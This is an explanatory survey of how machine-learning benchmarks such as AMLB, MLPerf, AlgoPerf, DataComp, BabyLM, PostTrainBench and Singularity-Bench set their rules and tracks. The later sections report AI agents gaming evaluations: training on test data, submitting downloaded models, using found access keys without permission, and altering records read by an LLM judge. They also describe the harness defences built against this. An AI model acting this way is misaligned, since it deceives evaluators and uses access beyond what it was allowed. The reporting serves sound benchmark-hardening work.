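Some tools are designed for users who look at early results, then change the search or add a column. AMLB's interface has no step for this. AMLB can still test such a tool if it can run unattended, but the score leaves out what the user would have contributed. MLJAR, for example, has a mode for exploring data, but the published comparison covers only the two modes designed to produce accurate models.

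Even if the harness showed intermediate results, a fair test of an interactive system would still need people. Their skill would affect the scores, so each tool would need many users. If AUCs varied between users of the same tool with a standard deviation of 0.02, detecting a difference of 0.01 between two tools would take 64 users of each, by the formula for the number of runs in a fair comparison. A scripted user would be cheaper and identical for every tool, but the result would apply to real users only if they behaved like the script.

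### NaiveAutoML and its stopping rule

Changing a tool's settings to fit a harness's time limit can make the evaluation misleading, as with NaiveAutoML. The package is designed to find an adequate model quickly. It picks a type of model using default settings, then improves the pipeline one step at a time. It normally stops after 100 rounds of tuning without improvement, which may be long before the one-hour limit.

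Gijsbers and colleagues wrote the integration with the package's developers. They raised the 100 rounds to ten billion, effectively disabling early stopping, so that the package would use a similar amount of time to the others. They also changed the time limit for evaluating a single candidate from the default ten seconds, which was too short for large datasets, to 5% of the total time, or three minutes in a one-hour run.

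Three minutes was still too short for NaiveAutoML to finish evaluating a random forest in many cases, so it had to settle for very simple models that train quickly. Its scores were poor, although its developers had earlier found it about as good as auto-sklearn. The developers confirmed the cause, which was also visible in the logs. A later release had raised the default to five minutes, but the benchmark team had not noticed. They think ten minutes might have reproduced the earlier results. They left NaiveAutoML out of the main analysis and published its scores separately with an explanation.

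Leaving it out was reasonable, because the scores mostly reflected a bad setting. But the team had reason to suspect the setting only because the developers' own results were so different. A smaller drop in scores caused by an unsuitable setting in another package could easily go unnoticed.

Switching off early stopping may also have been unnecessary. AMLB accepts runs from other packages that stop well before the time limit, so it could have let NaiveAutoML stop by its own rule and reported the time used. That would have tested the package as its users normally run it, though the package would still have needed a suitable limit for each candidate. The developers plan to make that limit unnecessary by having the package adjust its evaluation effort automatically.

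## Separate divisions and open tracks: how benchmarks make room for excluded methods

A benchmark can test tools that its main rules exclude by opening a second division or track with looser rules. MLE-bench's maintainers added a separate table only after a dispute, but other benchmarks had two sets of rules from the start.

### MLPerf's closed and open divisions

MLPerf Training, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, scores a computer system by how long it takes to train a model to a target quality. In version 5.0, for example, one task is to train a recommendation model on advertising data until its AUC reaches 0.8032. Entrants choose their own hardware, from a single machine to a large cluster.

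Entrants in the closed division of MLPerf Training must use the same model as a reference program, so that the results compare hardware and software, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. An older MLCommons description, *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results*, also required the same optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights. Kanter, who heads MLPerf, describes closed entries as mathematically equivalent to the reference. Entrants may change the batch size (the number of examples per training step), numerical precision and padding, but not the number of layers or the random order of the data.

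Entrants have to be free to set some hyperparameters because the best values depend on the size of the machine. Suppose eight chips process 256 examples per step. With the same load on each chip, a cluster of 512 chips would process 16,384. Settings that suit the small batch often fail with the large one, but if MLPerf fixed the batch size at 256, most of the cluster would sit idle. MLPerf also lets entrants adopt better hyperparameters from one another during the review, which helps teams that had less time for tuning.

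Training time also depends on luck, so entrants repeat each run several times, drop the fastest and slowest, and average the rest. Results still vary by about 2.5% on image tasks and 5% on others, so a lead of 3% on a language task may be chance. MLCommons also increases the recorded time of runs that reach the target in fewer passes through the data than the reference program needs with the same hyperparameters. If the reference needs four passes and an entry finishes in three, taking 60 minutes, the entry's official time is 80 minutes.

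The closed division excludes tools for finding a better model, such as architecture search. These tools can compete in the open division, which allows a different model. In the design that Mattson (2020) presented, both divisions use the same dataset and target quality.

An invented example shows why readers can't compare times across the divisions. In the closed division, machine A trains the reference model in 10,000 steps of 0.36 seconds, which takes an hour. Machine B needs 0.54 seconds per step, so it would take 90 minutes. Its maker enters the open division with a model that reaches the target in 4,000 steps of 0.45 seconds, or 30 minutes. B's time is then half of A's, although B runs the reference model more slowly.

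MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who compares an open result with a closed one to list every way the open result fails to qualify as closed. Offenders must take the material down within three business days, and MLCommons can bar them from future rounds. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*, AMD entered its result for a text-to-video model in the open division of MLPerf's benchmark for running finished models, which limits direct comparison with its rivals' closed results.

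Only members and test partners of MLCommons may submit results for review. Anyone else can run the benchmark but must label the score "unverified". MLCommons' *CORRECTION* (2026), the June announcement of version 6.0, reports that 24 organisations entered 95 different systems, but it doesn't separate closed entries from open ones.

### AlgoPerf: tuning trials or a single setting

AlgoPerf, another MLCommons benchmark, compares training algorithms. It reverses MLPerf's approach by letting entrants change the optimizer while keeping the models and hardware the same for everyone. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first competition, which was open to anyone and drew 18 submissions from ten teams.

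The competition had eight main tasks, called workloads, including speech recognition, translation and image classification. For each workload, an entry had to train a given network to a target score as quickly as possible. The entry could control how the weights changed, the schedule for the learning rate (the size of each change) and how training examples were grouped into batches. It could set only the batch size separately for each workload.

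Hyperparameters were the main difficulty, because an algorithm can look fast if its developers spent weeks tuning it. AlgoPerf dealt with this through two rulesets:

| | External tuning | Self-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the entrant supplies | One search space for all workloads | A complete algorithm with nothing left to set |
| Trials per workload | Five, in parallel | One |
| Time that counts | The fastest successful trial | The whole run, including any tuning |
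| Time limit | The standard limit | Three times the standard limit |
| Repetitions | Five, with the median as the result | Five, with the median as the result |
| Entries in the results, besides the baseline | Ten | Five |

Under AlgoPerf's external tuning rules, only the fastest of five trials counts, which suits a user who can run trials on several machines at once. A self-tuning algorithm may experiment with its own settings, but the time this takes counts towards its result. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* for AlgoPerf, the organisers ran every entry themselves and published the code and logs.

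Distributed Shampoo won the external-tuning ruleset, training about 28% faster on average than the baseline, a carefully tuned relative of Adam. Adam, the most popular optimizer, adjusts each weight separately, while Shampoo also takes account of how weights in the same layer are related. Schedule-Free AdamW won the self-tuning ruleset, training about 8% faster than that ruleset's baseline. It averages the weights during training, so the user doesn't have to plan how the learning rate should fall. The other four self-tuning entries scored well below the baseline.

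These averages are too kind to unreliable algorithms, because they treat a missed target as if the algorithm had reached it exactly at the time limit. One entry had a valid time on only four of the eight workloads, yet it came third by average speed-up. AlgoPerf therefore ranks entries by a different score. Let $\rho(\tau)$ be the share of workloads on which an algorithm takes at most $\tau$ times as long as the fastest entry. The score is

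$$\frac{1}{\tau_{\max} - 1} \int_1^{\tau_{\max}} \rho(\tau)\, d\tau,$$

with $\tau_{\max} = 4$ in the first competition. Suppose an algorithm is the fastest on half of the workloads, takes twice as long as the fastest on a quarter, and misses the target on the rest. Then $\rho$ is 0.5 up to $\tau = 2$ and 0.75 from there to 4, and the score is $(0.5 + 1.5)/3$, or about 0.67.

### The cost of using one setting everywhere

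The organisers have since changed the rules. Whenever the first self-tuning winner reached a target, it did so within the standard time limit, so the threefold allowance was unnecessary. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) presents a new version of the benchmark with half that allowance, newer GPUs and a ninth workload, a language model. Among the 13 self-tuning entries it reports, a corrected Schedule-Free AdamW came first again, although it reached the target on only six of the nine workloads.

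They also measured how much four algorithms lose when a single setting has to serve every workload. For each algorithm, they tried 100 settings on all nine workloads. The scores in the table are the time limit divided by the time needed, averaged over the workloads. An algorithm that needed half the time limit on every workload would score 2.

| Algorithm | Hyperparameters searched | Best setting for each workload | Best single setting | Share kept |
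| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NAdamW | 3 | 1.51 | 0.99 | 65.5% |
| DiLoCo | 4 | 1.28 | 0.79 | 61.4% |
| Muon | 5 | 1.97 | 0.93 | 47.0% |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 1.40 | 0.58 | 41.5% |

Muon is clearly faster than NAdamW when each is tuned separately for each workload, but NAdamW is slightly ahead when each must use one setting for all workloads. The winner can therefore depend on the ruleset. The exact shares are less certain, because some runs never reached the target and the researchers estimated when they would have. Picking the best of 100 settings for each workload also allows far more tuning than the five trials of the first competition, so the table probably overstates the gain from external tuning.

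A strict target can also lower a good method's ranking. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made all the targets 12% easier, Muon rose from sixth place to first. The second-place entry was a version of AdEMAMix, but it was in effect a well-tuned AdamW, because its main new feature switches on gradually over 500,000 steps and the workloads last at most about 113,000. A version that used the feature properly came 12th.

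### DataComp and BabyLM: contests over data

DataComp, a contest launched in 2023, fixes the model, the training program and the amount of training, and lets entrants choose the data. The models learn to match images with captions, and the organisers supply a pool of up to 12.8 billion pairs from the web. In the filtering track, entrants may only select from this pool. In the "bring your own data" track, they may add pairs from elsewhere, as long as these don't overlap with the test data. The contest comes in four sizes, so a university group can enter a small one without a large cluster.

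Every entry's model trains on the same number of examples, counting repeats, so a model whose entrant keeps only a small part of the pool trains on those pairs several times. The organisers' best selection from the full pool contained 1.4 billion pairs, and the model trained on each about nine times. It classified 79.2% of the photographs in ImageNet correctly without training on that collection's labels. OpenAI's CLIP, a model of the same design with the same amount of training, reached 75.5%. Since only the data differed, the 3.7-point difference is good evidence that better selection helps.

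AMLB and DataComp exclude nearly opposite kinds of tools. A program that only finds or filters data can win on DataComp but can't compete on AMLB, because it builds no model. DataComp's "bring your own data" track would even suit tools that search outside collections. An AutoML package or a new optimizer is no use on DataComp, because the organisers have already fixed the choices it would make.

BabyLM entrants train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by early adolescence, or on 10 million in a smaller track. This limit excludes nearly every existing pretrained model. In 2023, both of these "strict" tracks also prescribed the texts, while a "loose" track allowed other material such as images and audio. In 2024, the organisers let entrants assemble their own texts within the word limit and replaced the loose track with one for images and text. No entry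 in the new track beat the organisers' baselines.

BabyLM at first limited only the number of words in the training data, so a team with more computing power could train on the same words many more times. The 2025 rules limited compute too, by allowing at most ten passes over the data, or a billion words in total for the larger track. That year, the organisers also added a track in which a model learns by interacting with another model.

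### PostTrainBench: agents that collect their own data

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) lets language-model agents choose both the data and the method for training a model, which AMLB and DataComp's filtering track do not. Each agent receives a small base model, which has mostly learned to continue text, and has ten hours on one H100 GPU to improve its score on one benchmark, such as school mathematics or programming. The agent gets no training data or starter code, but it has internet access. It may not train on the benchmark's test data, change the scoring program or submit a different model. Four base models and seven benchmarks make 28 combinations.

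The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the versions that their developers had trained as assistants. The agents did best on narrow tasks. On a test of calling software functions, one agent raised Gemma-3-4B to 89%, while Google's assistant version scored 67%. But Google trained its version for many purposes, while the agent trained the model only for this test.

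The average overstates how much the base models learned. They often fail simply because they answer in the wrong format. When Rank and colleagues showed the base models a few worked examples and dropped the chat format, the average rose to 18.1% without any training. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions where guessing gives 25%, the base models scored 8.5% and the best agent's models 25.5%. The average gives each benchmark a weight proportional to

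$$\frac{1}{s_{\text{assistant}} - s_{\text{base}}},$$

where the two scores are those of the developers' assistant versions and the base models. By this formula, GPQA counts about three times as much as the function-calling test. About 3.8 points of the best agent's 15.7-point gain come from raising GPQA to the level of guessing.

Agents can also measure their progress on the target benchmark. In a published example, an agent scored its models on 150 of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, so it guided its work using most of the problems that decided its result. PostTrainBench bars training on test data but allows this kind of feedback. A ten-hour run leaves time for only a few training attempts, which limits the selection bias. But HumanEval is small, and a single score of 37% has a standard error of nearly four percentage points.

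Some agents broke the rules by training on test data, downloading finished assistant models instead of training their own, or using access keys they had found to generate training data without permission. A language model checks each run for substituted models and test data, and any run that fails gets the base model's score. This penalty is mild. Suppose an honest run would score 20%, an undetected cheating run 50%, and a detected one the base model's 7.5%. Cheating would then raise the average score unless the check caught at least 71% of cases.

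PostTrainBench has attracted specialised tools. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several, including DataMaster, which searches for useful training data and records what worked, and ANDES, which generates data to correct a model's weaknesses. Both would be of little use on AMLB. Another, AutoTrainess, guides the agent through planning, training and evaluation and, according to *TrainExplorer* (2026), incorporates human training expertise. PostTrainBench therefore also tests tools that supply a strategy, although it was designed to give agents no predefined one.

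### Singularity-Bench: fixed data and no internet

*Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) also lets agents choose their methods, but it supplies the training data and blocks internet access. Its six tasks cover different parts of building an AI system. In one, an agent designs and trains a language model from scratch in 12 hours on four GB300 GPUs, using eight million supplied documents. In another, the agent chooses its training data from about 700 billion tokens of supplied text, far more than it has time to use. Other tasks include training a coding agent and building software that runs a large model efficiently.

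For each task, the researchers ran an established solution by human engineers on the same hardware. They also applied some of the agents' finer rules to the human solutions. In the coding-agent task, for example, they switched off an extra training signal that agents may not use. An agent's overall score is the average ratio of its results to the human ones, where equal performance on a task counts as 1 and a failed task counts as 0.

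Of the 11 agents, only Claude Code with Opus 5.5 matched or beat the human solutions on all six tasks. It had the highest overall score, 1.25, while the other ten averaged 0.60. On the task of choosing training text, its result was 1.82 times the human one. Without that task, its average would be 1.14, still above the human level but by a much smaller margin.

Zhou and colleagues also tested how well their harness resisted cheating. They had language models propose cheats and told another model to carry them out. Many cheats succeeded against Harbor, a widely used evaluation framework, in all six tasks. Several still worked after a language model was added as a judge, partly because an agent could alter the records the judge read.

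Even the ban on outside data was hard to enforce, because an agent needs a connection to its own language model and can use that connection to generate forbidden training data. In an informal run of an earlier version, an agent misused the connection to test its work on models outside the permitted set.

The researchers' improved framework, Breakwater, controls which models an agent can call, stops leftover processes, checks for altered system files, and keeps a log that the agent can't read or change. It also runs the agent's code in a restricted environment before the final scoring. Breakwater caught every attack the researchers tried, but they designed it with these attacks in mind, so the result can't show how well it would catch new ones.

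### What each benchmark fixes

The table also includes the bulk-labelling benchmark by Sonthalia and colleagues.

| Benchmark or track | Data | Compute | Scores available during the work | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMLB | Fixed | One or four hours on eight processors | The tool's own validation scores | Free, but only open-source packages |
| MLE-bench | Fixed, though some agents search the web | Recommended, not enforced | The agent's own validation scores | Free, except copied solutions |
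| MLPerf, closed | Fixed | Free | Progress towards the target | Fixed model, some free hyperparameters |
| MLPerf, open | Fixed | Free | Progress towards the target | Free |
| AlgoPerf, external tuning | Fixed | Fixed, with several trials | Progress towards the target | Free training algorithm, fixed model |
| AlgoPerf, self-tuning | Fixed | Fixed, with one trial | Progress towards the target | Free training algorithm, fixed model |
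| DataComp, filtering | Chosen from a shared pool | Fixed | Public test tasks | Fixed |
| DataComp, own data | Free, except test data | Fixed | Public test tasks | Fixed |
| BabyLM (2025) | Limited number of words | Limited passes through the data | Public tasks, with some hidden | Free |
| PostTrainBench | Free, except test data | Ten hours on one GPU | Scores on the target benchmark | Free, fixed base model |
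| Singularity-Bench | Supplied | Fixed for each task | The agent's own tests | Mostly free |
| Sonthalia and colleagues | Unlabelled items and the web, with label sources blocked | Ten hours on one GPU and a token budget | The agent's own tests | Free |

Every row fixes at least one thing. If entrants could choose their own data and method and use any amount of compute, the result would mostly show who had the largest budget. A tool that one benchmark excludes can often compete on another, so a developer may not need a new track on AMLB to get a fair test.

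### Few entries, more policing and comparisons across tracks

A separate track is useful only if enough people enter it. AlgoPerf's first self-tuning ruleset had five entries besides the baseline, and only one beat the baseline. That result shows that automatic tuning is difficult, but it is little evidence of which approach works best. There were 13 entries in 2026, but they represent only seven algorithms because some are versions of the same method.

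Heavy computing requirements are one reason a benchmark may have few entrants. In AlgoPerf's first competition, scoring an external-tuning entry took an average of 3,469 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, and scoring a self-tuning entry took 1,847. Both rulesets together took about 49,240 hours. On Singularity-Bench, testing one agent takes around 350 GPU-hours, and one of the tasks needs 16 of the newest GPUs at once. PostTrainBench is much easier to enter. Renting GPUs for all 28 combinations costs up to $840, and the agent's language model is an additional cost.

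Looser rules also take more work to enforce, especially when agents can use the internet. Sonthalia and colleagues send all traffic through a program that blocks sites with the answers or with models trained on them. Because the list of blocked sites may be incomplete, they also have a language model audit every run. In a contest called Parameter Golf, OpenAI itself reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* also reports new difficulties in reviewing, attributing and scoring entries. This extra work is worthwhile when a track tests something that the strict contest can't, such as finding good data. It is harder to justify for a single unusual tool, which its developers could test in a separate study.

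Readers may also compare scores from different tracks, even if the organisers advise against it. Based on the published times from AlgoPerf's first competition, Schedule-Free AdamW scores about 0.85 in the self-tuning ruleset and Distributed Shampoo about 0.78 under external tuning. The higher score doesn't show that Schedule-Free AdamW is the better algorithm, because each score is relative to the fastest entries in its own ruleset, and the self-tuning field was weaker. When Kasimbeg and colleagues scored the same self-tuning entry against the external-tuning field, it got 0.48 and would have come eighth.

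That check also allowed a meaningful comparison between the rulesets. On the seven workloads that both winners trained successfully, Distributed Shampoo was about 24% faster, but it had five parallel trials while Schedule-Free AdamW had one. A user can weigh that speedup against the price of four more machines. Other benchmarks with several tracks could do the same by running at least one entry under both rulesets, which would help readers more than a warning not to compare.
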